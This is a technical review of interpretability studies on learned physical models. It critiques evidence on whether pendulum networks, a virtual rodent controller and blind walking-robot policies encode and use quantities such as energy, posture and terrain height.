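| Output | Slope | Compared with a random direction | τ |
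|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next state | 0.0000 | 0.3 times | −0.01 |
| Turning point, from the head | 0.0891 | 25.1 times | +0.97 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the network represents energy but doesn't use it to predict the next state. This is physically plausible because the angle after 0.02 seconds is roughly θ + 0.02ω and the velocity is roughly ω + 0.02g sin θ, and neither formula includes energy.

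The R² of 1.00 is weak evidence that the network learned anything about energy, because Liao and Cao report no untrained network for comparison. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) includes that comparison for networks that predict fluid flow. In an untrained network, one direction in the activations tracked the fluid's energy with a correlation of 0.95.

One of Liao and Cao's checks also suggests that the pendulum's energy is a by-product. When they forced the network's activity through a layer of only two neurons, the R² for energy fell to about 0.003. Two neurons can represent the angle and velocity but little else. A wider layer contains many nonlinear functions of those two variables, and a probe can add them up to get energy even if no later part of the network does.

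### A network that uses energy can also score zero

A transfer correlation near zero doesn't show that the network doesn't use energy. A network could store energy and the direction of motion separately, and compute velocity from them. Suppose a pendulum passes the lowest point at 2 radians per second, and its energy is replaced with that of a pendulum passing at 4. The predicted velocity changes from 2 to 4 if the pendulum is moving right, and from −2 to −4 if it is moving left. Over equal numbers of rightward and leftward swings, these changes of +2 and −2 cancel and τ is zero, even though the network computes speed entirely from energy.

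Even replacing the whole layer would give the same score, because the output would then be the donor's next state, and in balanced data a signed angle or velocity is uncorrelated with energy. The slope averages out in the same way, so it doesn't change the result.

This objection assumes that Liao and Cao measured a signed angle or velocity, but they describe their measure only as the prediction projected onto the "invariant-sensitive output coordinate". Still, their own rule supports the objection, since they expect τ to be near zero whenever the quantity is a nonlinear function of the outputs with no linear part, as energy is here. They write that the next-state test measures "how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates". They present this as the explanation for energy being unused, but it is also a reason to doubt that the test can detect use.

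A better measure would be the energy calculated from the predicted angle and velocity. In the imagined network, this energy would rise by 6 units whichever way the pendulum was moving. Liao and Cao could repeat their test with this measure without retraining anything.

### How much the trained head shows

The value of +0.97 is not surprising, because a head trained to output the turning point has to depend on energy. If the head were a copy of a perfect energy probe, swapping the energy reading would change the head's output by exactly the energy difference, so τ would be 1 whatever the original network did.

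Liao and Cao anticipate this objection and reply that the activations, the probe and the swap are identical in the two tests, so the representation can't explain the different results. They attribute the difference to the training objective. They are right about the representation, but the original network's objective never changed. They attached a new head to that network and found that the new head used the information about energy.

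The head is still a useful check on the method. It shows that swapping along û can pass a different energy to a later part of a network, so the near-zero result for the next state doesn't come from a useless probe direction.

The size of the head's effect is also uncertain. With an estimator that Liao and Cao call conservative, τ for the pendulum's head was only +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.28. The effect is probably real, since the p-value of 0.0033 is the smallest that their 300 random shuffles could produce. But a τ of +0.17 would suggest much weaker dependence than a τ of +0.97.

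Better evidence for the role of the objective comes from separate networks trained on a simulated wave described by 32 numbers. A probe recovered the wave's energy with an R² of 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state and 0.99 from one trained on an energy-related target, so the objective affected how well energy could be decoded. With an R² of only 0.13, the next-state predictor is a poor example of a network that encodes energy without using it, although the paper's summary table lists the other network's 0.99 beside the predictor's near-zero τ.

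Their other main reply uses momentum, a weighted sum of velocities. For two masses joined by a spring, they report that τ went from −1.02 to +0.60 when they replaced the output with a nonlinear function of momentum. A correlation cannot be below −1, so the −1.02 must be mislabelled or wrong, and an appendix gives −0.69 for what appears to be the same test. This doesn't directly affect the pendulum figures, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

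### Accuracy outside the training range

Liao and Cao also argue that their measure predicts failures that a probe would miss. They took twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. The probe's R² was 1.00 for every model. They then computed a "deployment gap", which is τ for a head trained on the relevant quantity minus τ for the model's own output.

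Six models had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 14% outside the training range. The other six had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 100%. Across all twelve, the correlation between gap and accuracy was +0.97.

The gap has a real advantage over the probe score, which could not have warned anyone about the six failures. But its correlation with accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the models form two tight groups, and any measure that separated them would correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. A harder test would be whether the gap also correctly ranks models that rely partly on the shortcut.

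### When one direction is not enough

Like ablation, a swap can have little effect if the network also carries the quantity elsewhere. Liao and Cao warn that swapping along a single direction therefore understates use. They trained pendulum networks of different widths and tested an energy-related head on each:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | R² for energy | τ for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | +0.36 |
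| 8 | 0.97 | +0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | +0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | +0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | +0.19 |

They interpret the decline after 16 neurons as growing redundancy. If so, the test can barely detect energy in a wide network even when the output has to depend on it. To guard against this, they also swapped 5 and 16 directions at once and found next-state slopes no larger than for random directions. That helps with redundancy, but opposite swings can still cancel.

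To find out how widely the energy encoding is spread, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features, with a penalty that encourages it to use few of them at a time. They applied it to a pendulum network with 16 hidden neurons and got 58 active features. One had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with energy. Ablating it changed the output about seven times as much as ablating a random feature, but the change was small (0.015 against 0.0022). The energy encoding therefore looks distributed across many features, one of which tracks energy fairly well. However, this network was trained on an energy-related target, so the result doesn't show how the next-state predictor encodes energy.

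Work on video models supports the warning about single directions. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, tried to change the direction of a ball's motion as decoded from a network's activations. Changing the activations along one probe direction left the result more than 80 degrees from the target angle, but using all the probe directions they had found in that layer brought the error below half a degree. If they had tested only one direction, they might have concluded that the network didn't use this information.

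Moving activations along a single probe direction is sometimes enough to change a model's output. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), doing so in three video generators made balls that would have rolled left roll right. Pushing the opposite way never had this effect, as expected. But in Modgil's fluid networks, one direction almost perfectly decoded how energy was divided between large and small swirls, yet moving the activations along it had no effect on the output. Modgil labels this result exploratory.

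A low probe score is also an unreliable guide to what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In their middle layers, swapping some activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations did not change it.

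### Energy as the regulated variable in a swing-up

Energy is more useful to a swing-up controller than to a next-state predictor, because the controller has to build up energy over several swings. In *Swinging up a Pendulum by Energy Control* (1996; journal version 2000), Åström and Furuta designed a controller that accelerates the pendulum's pivot to drive its energy to the value it has when the rod stands still and upright. A different controller then catches the rod near the top.

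The online textbook *Underactuated Robotics* gives the equivalent rule for a motor that turns the rod. Energy changes at a rate of torque × angular velocity, so pushing with the motion adds energy and pushing against it removes energy. The rule is

torque = −k × ω × (energy − target energy)

where k is a positive constant. For the Gym pendulum with its default settings, the energy is ω²/6 + 5 cos θ, which is 5 for a rod at rest upright and −5 for one at rest hanging down. With k = 0.1 and the usual torque limit of 2, the rule gives these torques at the lowest point of the swing:

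| Angular velocity | Energy minus target | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8.5 | 2 (at the limit) |
| −3 | −8.5 | −2 (at the limit) |
| 8 | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| −8 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

This controller regulates energy, not the angle. It brings the rod to the top, but a small disturbance there can send it around another full turn, so a second controller has to take over.

A policy trained on reward might do something simpler. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) describes a swing-up policy written as short, readable code. It first pushes at full strength in the direction of motion, then switches to linear feedback. The first stage adds energy to the pendulum, but it needs only the sign of the velocity to choose which way to push.

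Watching the pendulum swing might not be enough to tell the two designs apart. Åström and Furuta found that when the available acceleration is small, the fastest possible swing-up begins with the same actions as energy control. Swapping energy readings inside a learned policy would therefore help distinguish them, but Liao and Cao's test needs some changes first.

As the table shows, the same energy error requires opposite torques on leftward and rightward swings, so a τ computed from torque alone could be near zero even for a policy that regulates energy perfectly. The experimenter should instead measure torque × angular velocity, using the rod's true velocity. With this measure, τ should be negative, because raising the energy reading should make the policy add less energy. Liao and Cao, however, count only positive values as use. States where the torque is at its limit of 2 are uninformative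 because a modest change in the reading would not change the torque.

The swap may also change the policy's readings of angle and velocity, since these can share neurons with the energy reading. The experimenter should check those two readings and hold them fixed where possible. If the torque still responds to the energy reading, a disturbance test can establish whether the policy regulates energy. The experimenter adds energy by kicking the pendulum during the swing, and a policy that regulates energy should remove the excess before the rod reaches the top.

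Nobody seems to have published this test on a learned swing-up policy. The closest paper in subject is *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which explains differences in a pendulum policy's reward in terms of angle and velocity but does not look for energy inside the network. It found that one policy did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical.

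*Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) trains a swing-up controller that learns an extra energy term, which makes the combined energy lowest at the upright position. But the controller's equations include energy by design, so finding energy there would not indicate whether a policy trained on reward alone learns to use energy.

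## Body posture in the virtual rodent

Two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity, describe a pendulum's state, but a simulated rat has dozens of joints. A network could represent the rat's posture as joint angles, paw positions or whole movements such as rearing. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) looked for these representations with methods that neuroscientists use on real brains. In 2024, much of the same team trained a new controller to copy the movements of real rats and compared its activity with recordings from the rats' brains.

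### One network for four tasks

Merel and colleagues based the virtual rodent's body on measurements of laboratory rats. The policy controls 38 actuators, and those in the spine, neck and tail pull tendons that move several joints together. The policy observes posture, since its inputs include the joint angles and their velocities, the positions of the head and paws relative to the pelvis, the direction of upright, touch at the paws, and the body's velocity and acceleration. It also receives a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the rodent's head.

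One network learned four tasks. It was rewarded for running at a target velocity along a corridor with gaps to jump. It also had to collect blue orbs in a maze and climb out of a hilly bowl. In the two-tap task, it had to touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 700 to 900 milliseconds later. The network was not told which task it was in, so it had to recognize the task from the camera image.

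The image and body inputs first go to an LSTM called the core. Its output goes to the policy layers, a stack of one to three more LSTMs that choose the action. The learning signal from the policy layers does not flow back into the core, so the core is trained only to predict future reward. The policy layers also receive the body inputs directly, so they can get detailed posture without the core. Training therefore puts little pressure on the core to preserve detailed posture.

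### Comparing a layer's activity with movement

Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials per task from each version of the network. They described the movement with eight sets of features, including joint angles, joint speeds, actuator forces, and slow (0.3 to 5 Hz) and fast (5 to 25 Hz) components of whole-body motion. For each set, they sorted the recorded moments into 50 clusters of similar movement and averaged the layer's activity within each cluster.

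They then made a 50-by-50 table for the layer, in which each entry is the dot product of the average activity in two clusters. A second table did the same for the movement features. The score that compares the two, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = (sum of products of matching entries) / (size of table 1 × size of table 2)

where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern.

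CKA cannot distinguish a localized encoding from a distributed one, because rotating a layer's code leaves every dot product unchanged. The earlier pendulum networks A and B would have a CKA of exactly 1 with each other, even though A has an angle neuron and a velocity neuron while B has two neurons that each mix angle and velocity.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Suppose the torso angle in three clusters is −1, 0 and 1. Neuron 1's activations equal the angle, and neuron 2's are 1, −2 and 1 for unrelated reasons. A linear probe on the two neurons recovers the angle with an R² of 1, but the CKA between the layer and the angle is only 0.32, because neuron 2 varies more and dominates the layer's table. CKA measures how much of a layer's activity a feature accounts for, which can be small even when a probe can decode the feature perfectly.

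The core and the policy layers differed in several ways:

| | Core | Policy layers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time scale of activity | 1 to 10 seconds | Less than a second |
| Match with movement | Moderate, better for slow features | Stronger for fast features |
| Activity during the same behaviour in different tasks | Mostly different | Fairly similar |

In networks with three policy layers, the first layer matched slow features better and the last matched fast ones better. Even the last layer did not strongly match joint movements or forces, although it was only one step from the actuators. Merel and colleagues conclude that the network mainly represents behaviours rather than forces. But by the argument above, the last layer may encode each force accurately in directions that account for little of its activity.

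Some of the match with posture probably does not come from training, because the policy layers receive the joint angles directly. The paper describes no comparison with an untrained network.

The timing of single neurons gives better evidence about how the encoding is spread. During the two-tap task, different neurons peaked at different moments, and together the peaks covered the whole interval between the taps. A plot of neurons sorted by peak time is weak evidence, because sorting would produce a diagonal even from random fluctuations. But Merel and colleagues also found sequences in the policy layers during running, and the order was largely the same in different tasks, which sorting alone cannot explain. The stage of a stride therefore seems to be encoded across many neurons, each marking part of the cycle. This evidence concerns the progress of a movement, and the study does not establish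 whether a single joint angle has its own neuron.

### Silencing neurons and replaying their activity

Merel and colleagues also intervened on neurons in two trained networks during the two-tap task. Both networks reliably produced particular movements to reach the orb, such as rearing up or making a spinning jump. They ranked neurons by how strongly their activity changed during these movements, and held chosen groups at their average values between the first and second taps.

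Holding the activity of 64 neurons fixed in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. The same kind of intervention in the core left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb. These results fit the division of labour in the table. They are stronger evidence than CKA because they concern what the network uses.

The ablation provides little evidence about whether the jump depends on only a few neurons. Each layer has 128 neurons, and the researchers disabled 64 in the final policy layer. The rodent could have lost the jump because a few of those 64 were essential or because all of them contributed a little. Removing 64 randomly chosen neurons would have helped to show whether the ranking had found neurons that were unusually important to the jump, but the paper does not describe such a test.

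In a complementary experiment, they overwrote a layer's internal state, moment by moment, with its average activity during another behaviour. This sometimes made the rat spin in the middle of the two-tap task. It worked more reliably in layers closer to the output, and replaying activity in the core tended to produce short dashes instead of spins. Success also depended on the rat's posture at the time, which is reasonable for a policy that responds to its body. The torques that start a spin from a standing posture may do something else in mid-stride.

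None of these experiments disturbed the body. For example, velocity is an obvious candidate for regulation because the corridor task rewards a target velocity, but Merel and colleagues did not push the rat forwards to test whether it would slow down again.

### Predicting the neurons of real rats

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, replaced the four tasks with imitation. They filmed freely moving rats with six cameras while recording neurons in the motor cortex or in the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. Software tracked 23 points on each rat and fitted the virtual skeleton to them. The recordings totaled 607 hours, and the training set contained 842 five-second clips.

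At every step, the controller receives the posture the real rat is about to take, usually over the next 100 milliseconds. An encoder compresses this reference movement into 60 numbers, and a decoder combines them with the current state of the virtual body to produce the 38 actions. Control theorists call such a function an inverse dynamics model because it computes the action that will take the body from its current state to a desired one.

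The reward compares the virtual body with the reference. One of its terms is

exp(−400 × squared distance between actual and reference positions of the extremities)

With distances in metres, the term is 0.85 for an overall error of 2 centimetres and 0.37 for an error of 5 centimetres. Other terms cover the body's horizontal position, orientation and joint velocities, and a small penalty discourages large forces.

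The trained controllers also imitated movements that were not in the training set. Aldarondo and colleagues could therefore run the virtual rat through the whole dataset and measure how well its activity predicted each real neuron's spikes in 20-millisecond bins. They fitted a separate regression for each neuron and each set of predictors, and scored it on data left out of the fit.

The score is the improvement in log-likelihood over a model that always predicts the neuron's average rate. For example, a neuron might average 0.2 spikes per bin while a regression predicts 0.6 for one bin. The regression then scores 0.70 for that bin if the neuron fires once and −0.40 if it doesn't fire. A regression can get a high total only if it raises its predictions in the bins where the neuron fires.

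Among the measured alternatives, which were joint angles, joint velocities, the positions and velocities of the tracked points, and forces inferred from the simulation, posture gave the best predictions. The network's activity gave better predictions than posture in both brain regions, and the first layer of the decoder gave the best of all. For most of the neurons that either could predict, the network's predictions were better than those from the best measured feature (p < 0.001). The article plots the margin but gives no single figure for it, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

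A year later, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a bug had dropped spikes from some recordings and wrongly excluded many neurons. Fixing it increased the dataset from 1,249 to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. They state that the conclusions still hold and that the effects are similar in size.

A decoder layer has an advantage over any single measured feature because it combines the body's current state with the upcoming movement. Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that some combination of measured features should predict the neurons just as well. But the decoder layer also predicted the neurons better than the controller's own inputs did, so pooling the information was not enough. The decoder must have transformed those inputs in a way that better matches the real neurons' activity.

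Two further checks suggest that learning to control the body matters. Networks trained to predict the body's next state, or to forecast future states from past ones, predicted neural activity no better than the controller did. Retraining the controller on bodies with unusual total mass or unusually heavy or light heads often made these predictions worse. The checks make it less likely that just any large network with the same inputs would have done as well, but the article does not describe the simplest control, an untrained copy of the controller.

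The results suggest that the real brain encodes posture in a distributed way with some specialization, because the movements of different body parts best predicted the activity of different neurons. They don't show whether the artificial network does the same, because Aldarondo and colleagues reduced the layer to its principal components before fitting each regression, and each component can mix every artificial neuron. A layer with one neuron per joint would have given the same predictions as a layer with a rotated version of that code.

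### The noise that a controller can tolerate

The encoder sets a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 60 numbers, and the decoder receives a random sample from each distribution. Aldarondo and colleagues used this noise to test the minimal intervention principle, the idea that a good controller corrects only the deviations that harm the task. For example, a person reaching for a cup can let the elbow's position vary as long as the hand gets to the cup.

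During training, a penalty pushes each of the 60 numbers towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0, the cost of a standard deviation σ is

½ × (σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 at σ = 1, 0.32 at σ = 0.5 and 1.81 at σ = 0.1. Precision is expensive, so the encoder should make a number precise only when noise in it would lower the imitation reward by more than the precision costs.

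The trained encoder varied its noise with the behaviour, so much that the 60 standard deviations alone could be used to tell rearing from walking. To test whether this pattern mattered, the team kept the total noise the same but either gave all 60 numbers equal noise or swapped the noise levels so that the most precise numbers became the noisiest. Both changes made the imitation worse and the failures more frequent.

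*The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated animals, lists this result among the study's main findings, as evidence for minimal intervention. The result is good evidence that the decoder uses the 60 numbers and is more sensitive to some than to others. But the penalty already rewards the encoder for putting noise where it does least harm, so the pattern is roughly what successful training should produce. The test also disturbs a signal inside the network, so it doesn't show which deviations of the body the controller corrects.

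### Newer animal bodies

*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the imitation method to run on a single graphics processor and applied it to a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and the forelimb of a mouse. Most of the paper concerns speed and accuracy, but it also applies PCA to the controllers' internal activity.

In the mouse forelimb, the first three principal components accounted for 98% of the variance in the encoder's output, about 55% in the early decoder layers and 78% in the last decoder layer. Low dimensionality is expected in the encoder's output and the last decoder layer because the limb has only four degrees of freedom and nine muscles. In the later decoder layers, the activity formed a loop, and each reach went around it once. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* plots the same kind of embedding with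 each point coloured by shoulder extension. A smooth colour gradient would suggest that the layer encodes the shoulder angle, but a linear probe would measure how accurately it does so.

The results for the fruit fly were more specific. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the encoder's output over windows of 0.06 seconds and found that walking speed changed smoothly along the first component, while the second and third captured the gait cycle. They found the same structure when they ran the analysis on the fly's joint angles. The encoder compresses the reference movement, so this structure may come entirely from the way flies walk and not from learning.

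Zhang and colleagues also reused the trained rat decoder in the bowl task. A new network learned to control the frozen decoder so that the rat left the bowl with a natural-looking gait, while a network that started from random weights failed with the same torque actuators. The decoder had evidently learned something general about moving the body. Another version of *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) mentions in its discussion that such models allow experiments that ablate particular units, but it doesn't report any.

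Other work also compares controllers with brains. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes recurrent networks by Almani and colleagues that predicted recorded neural activity in conditions the controllers had not been trained on. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) introduces a new rat body and modular models of neural circuits. If designers build known circuits into a controller, a localized signal may come from the design, as it did in the worm circuit that balanced a pole.

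### The gap between actual and reference pose

An advantage of imitation for studying regulation is that the experimenter knows the desired posture at every instant. The natural regulated quantity is the difference between the reference pose and the actual pose, and its target value is zero. The tasks of Merel and colleagues have no reference pose. Aldarondo and colleagues use one, but they do not report searching the hidden layers for this difference or testing the policy by pushing the body away from the reference.

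The tracking results hint that the controller regulates posture tightly and position only loosely, even though the reward includes both. Most of the virtual rat's error came from its centre of mass drifting away from the real rat's over time, while its posture stayed close. This resembles the cart-pole policy that holds up the pole and lets the cart roll away. But the simulation reset the rat whenever its body strayed too far, so the results leave out the worst posture errors.

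A correlation with the pose error would not be enough to show that a neuron encodes it, because the network's input already nearly contains the error. Aldarondo and colleagues express the reference relative to the current pose, and Zhang and colleagues feed their encoder the differences in joint angles, position and orientation. Suppose the knee is at 40 degrees, and its reference is 42 degrees now and 45 at the next step. The input is then 5 degrees, of which 2 are error and 3 are planned movement. In a controller that tracks well, planned movement will account for most of the variation in this input, and a neuron that follows planned movement could easily be mistaken for one that encodes the error.

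A probe for the pose error may have a low R² even if the layer encodes the error, because the error varies little when the policy tracks well, just as the angle of a well-balanced pole does.

The experimenter can separate the signals by changing the reference and the body independently:

| Change to the knee | Reference | Actual angle | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reference by 5° | +5° | 0° | +5° |
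| Lower the actual angle by 5° | 0° | −5° | +5° |
| Raise both by 5° | +5° | +5° | 0° |

A signal for the pose error should respond equally to the first two changes and ignore the third. The decoder is the place to look for this signal, because the encoder in Zhang and colleagues' design receives only differences and would respond in nearly this way without any training.

Changing such a signal and measuring the knee torque would show whether the decoder uses it. The disturbance test would then push the knee itself and compare the result with a replay of the original actions. The reference keeps moving, so a regulated knee should rejoin it rather than return to its angle before the push. The test needs a controller that outputs torques. Aldarondo and colleagues also trained versions that output desired positions, but in those a rule outside the network supplies part of the correction. With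 the same torque controller, pushing the whole body sideways would show whether it corrects position as well as posture.

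## Decoding unmeasured physical state from robots that walk without vision

The virtual rodent's controllers received the body's posture as an input, so posture appeared in their hidden layers, as expected. A legged robot without cameras is a harder test because it has no sensor for the height of the next stair or the slipperiness of the floor. Its policy can only infer them from what has happened to the legs over the past second or two. Two studies, from 2020 and 2026, trained decoders to recover such unmeasured variables from walking policies. In both, the policy's training also encouraged it to store this information, so reward alone may not explain what the decoders found.

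### A student that copies a teacher

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, built a controller that let the four-legged robot ANYmal walk through mud, snow and rubble using only joint sensors and an inertial sensor. They first trained a teacher in simulation with reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's ordinary measurements, the teacher received 71 numbers that a real robot cannot measure reliably. These were the terrain height at nine points around each foot, the tilt of the ground at each foot, friction, contact forces, which parts of each leg were touching something, and any outside force on the body. An encoder turned the 71 numbers into 64, called the latent vector, and later layers combined this vector with the ordinary measurements to choose an action.

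The student is the policy that runs on the real robot. In place of the teacher's encoder it has a temporal convolutional network, a feedforward network that reads a window of past measurements. The window holds 100 measurements taken 0.02 seconds apart, or two seconds of history. The student learned by imitating the teacher on states that the student itself had reached:

loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's latent − student's latent)²

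The latent term trains the student to reproduce, from its past measurements, a vector that the teacher computed from the true terrain and contacts. If a decoder can then recover terrain from the student's latent vector, the imitation loss is enough to explain it. Recovering terrain from the teacher's vector is also weak evidence about what reward teaches, because an encoder with random weights could compress 71 numbers into 64 without losing much information.

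Lee and colleagues used a teacher because a student with a shorter window failed to learn to walk when they trained it directly on reward.

### What the decoder recovered

After training, Lee and colleagues froze the student and trained a decoder to predict the teacher's extra inputs from the student's latent vector and current measurements. For contacts, which are either present or absent, they used the cross-entropy loss, −log(probability given to the true state). It is 0.11 if the decoder gives the true state a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. For every other quantity the decoder predicted both a value m and a standard deviation σ, with the loss

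(m − true value)² / (2σ²) + log σ

If m is wrong by 2 centimetres, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4. The decoder does best when σ matches the size of its usual error, so it provides a measure of uncertainty as well as an estimate.

The decoded friction fell as soon as a foot slipped on a wet whiteboard, stayed low during the crossing, and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The policy's window is also two seconds long, so the delay may just be the time the last slips took to leave it. With a 10-kilogram load on the robot's back, the decoded force pointed downward, although the simulator had never included a payload. In dense vegetation, the decoded force pointed against the direction of motion.

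These are examples, and Lee and colleagues give no overall accuracy. The decoder also has a hidden layer of 196 neurons, so unlike a linear probe, it can compute things that the policy never computed. It receives the current measurements too, so it may not need the latent vector for everything. For instance, a foot pressing on the ground leaves a gap between the desired and actual joint angles, and the measurements include those gaps. Training a second decoder on the measurements alone would have shown how much the latent vector adds.

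### After a foot hits a step

In the most detailed example, the robot meets a step 16.8 centimetres high. Its left front foot rises at most 12.9 centimetres on flat ground, so it hits the step. The robot then lifts the foot as high as 22.5 centimetres and gets over. Nobody programmed this reflex, though the teacher's reward included a term for lifting each swinging foot above the ground around it.

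When the foot struck the step, the decoded height of the ground in front of the front legs rose, and so did its uncertainty. The estimates then adjusted as the foot went over the step. Uncertainty stayed high after the robot had climbed up, which Lee and colleagues interpret as an expectation of rough ground. They also say that such decoding strongly indicates that the policy uses the decoded information "for decision making". Decoding alone can't establish that, but their further analysis provides stronger evidence.

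For each past moment i in the window, they computed

saliency of moment i = sum over measurements of |∂(commanded foot height) / ∂(measurement at moment i)|

The collision happened about 2.1 seconds into the recording. In gradient attribution applied to the inputs, the measurements from that moment kept a high saliency while the robot stepped up. At 3.4 seconds, the left front leg's joint readings from the collision still stood out.

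The window can affect the action only through the 64 numbers of the latent vector, so the vector must carry some information about the collision that changes how high the foot goes. That information could be an estimate of terrain height or just a lingering trace of "the left front foot hit something". Either could raise the foot, and a decoder could turn the trace into a plausible height. An experimenter could distinguish the two by shifting the latent vector until the decoded step is 10 centimetres higher, keeping the decoded contacts the same, and checking whether the commanded foot height rises. Lee and colleagues report no intervention on the latent vector.

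Students with shorter memory windows failed more often on steps, especially when the hind legs reached the step, so past information matters there. A student trained to copy only the teacher's actions, without the latent term in the loss, did about as well on slopes and against sideways forces but worse on steps. The paper does not report running the decoder on this student, which would have shown how much terrain information remains when no loss term directly trains for it.

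### Training the policy's memory to predict the terrain

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent policy without a teacher. Their method, SWAQ, trains the policy on reward and a reconstruction task at the same time. Using SWAQ, a humanoid and the four-legged Unitree Go1 both climbed real stairs without cameras.

At every step the humanoid's policy receives 50 numbers: the body's angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the velocity command, joint angles and velocities, the previous action and a gait phase signal. It does not receive the body's linear velocity or any information about the terrain. An LSTM with 256 units processes these inputs and feeds a layer of 256 neurons called the shared trunk. Two more hidden layers, of 256 and 128 neurons, lead to the action.

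During training, a decoder attached to the trunk predicts what the simulator will report one step later (0.02 seconds). Its targets are the linear velocity, a noise-free copy of the policy's 50 inputs, and the terrain height at 54 points. With y for the true values and ŷ for the decoder's predictions, the combined loss is

loss = PPO loss + λ × |W(y − ŷ)|²

where λ sets the weight of reconstruction and W puts the different quantities on comparable scales. Researchers call the added term an auxiliary loss. It changes the weights of the LSTM and the trunk, but not those of the two later layers, which learn from PPO alone. The robot runs without the decoder.

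A recording of the humanoid meeting its first stair shows that the terrain reconstruction depends on several contacts. When the left foot struck the riser, the reconstructed forward slope rose to 0.175 radians, against a true value of about 0.3. After further contacts it overshot and, 0.42 seconds after the collision, passed 0.5 radians. It moved back towards the true value once the left foot was standing on the first tread.

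### Probes near the action output

Pan and colleagues then froze the policy and fitted linear probes to the trunk and both later hidden layers using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They scored the probes in simulated environments not used for fitting. For quantities with several components, they weighted each component's R² by its variance.

Each quantity has two scores. One probe predicts the true value, and another predicts the value that the training decoder reconstructed. At the second hidden layer, the last one before the action, the humanoid's scores were:

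| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 inputs together | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocity | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Angular velocity | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Height scan (54 points) | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Terrain-height features | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Pan and colleagues stress that the reconstructions can be decoded up to this layer, even though the reconstruction loss never trains it directly. They conclude that the later layers align more closely with the network's own estimates than with the true values.

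We should expect probes to score higher on the reconstructions than on the true terrain, because the reconstructions are computed from the trunk and the true terrain isn't. Suppose that past contacts explain 60% of the variance in ground height and a blind robot cannot know the other 40%. A perfect reconstruction contains only the knowable part, so a probe that recovers this part exactly scores 1 on the reconstruction and 0.6 on the true height. The scores for true values are therefore the right measure of what the policy encodes about the world.

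Learning may also have little to do with why the reconstructions survive two more layers, since even layers with random weights preserve much of their input. Pan and colleagues describe no comparison with a policy head with random weights.

The 0.97 for all the inputs together mostly reflects the previous action. No signal scored higher than the previous action, so for the average to reach 0.97, joint velocity and angular velocity together can make up at most about 2% of the variance that was averaged. The previous action's high score is unsurprising because this layer feeds directly into the current action, and actions 0.02 seconds apart are usually similar, especially because the reward penalizes abrupt changes.

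The Go1's results were similar overall but differed from the humanoid's on two quantities. R² for the true direction of gravity was 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid, while R² for the reconstructed height scan was 0.72 on the Go1 and 0.92 on the humanoid. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1's network organizes its evidence about terrain around the tilt of the body, and the humanoid's around the shape of the ground. But a four-legged robot's body may tilt more on stairs than an upright torso, and the extra variance alone would raise R² for the direction of gravity.

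On the Go1, the probe for the true signed step edge, which presumably marks where the ground steps up or down, scored below zero. Similarly, the reconstructed terrain tends to smooth a stair edge into a slope. If a robot can't tell exactly where the edge is, the prediction with the least squared error is an average over the possible positions.

### Inputs, rewards and decodability

The grid below sorts the humanoid's quantities by whether the policy receives them as inputs and whether a reward term penalizes their deviation from a target. Both facts can be read from the design of the policy and its reward. The grid also gives the R² for decoding each quantity's true value from the second hidden layer.

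| | Reward penalizes deviation | No such reward term |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Gravity direction 0.69; angular velocity 0.46 | Previous action 0.97; joint velocity 0.50 |
| Not an input | Linear velocity 0.76 | Forward slope 0.66; height scan 0.54; terrain-height features 0.40 |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. The reward penalizes fast changes in the action but doesn't favour any particular action. Joint velocity affects a small penalty on power, and terrain height affects a penalty on how the feet clear the ground, but neither has a target value of its own.

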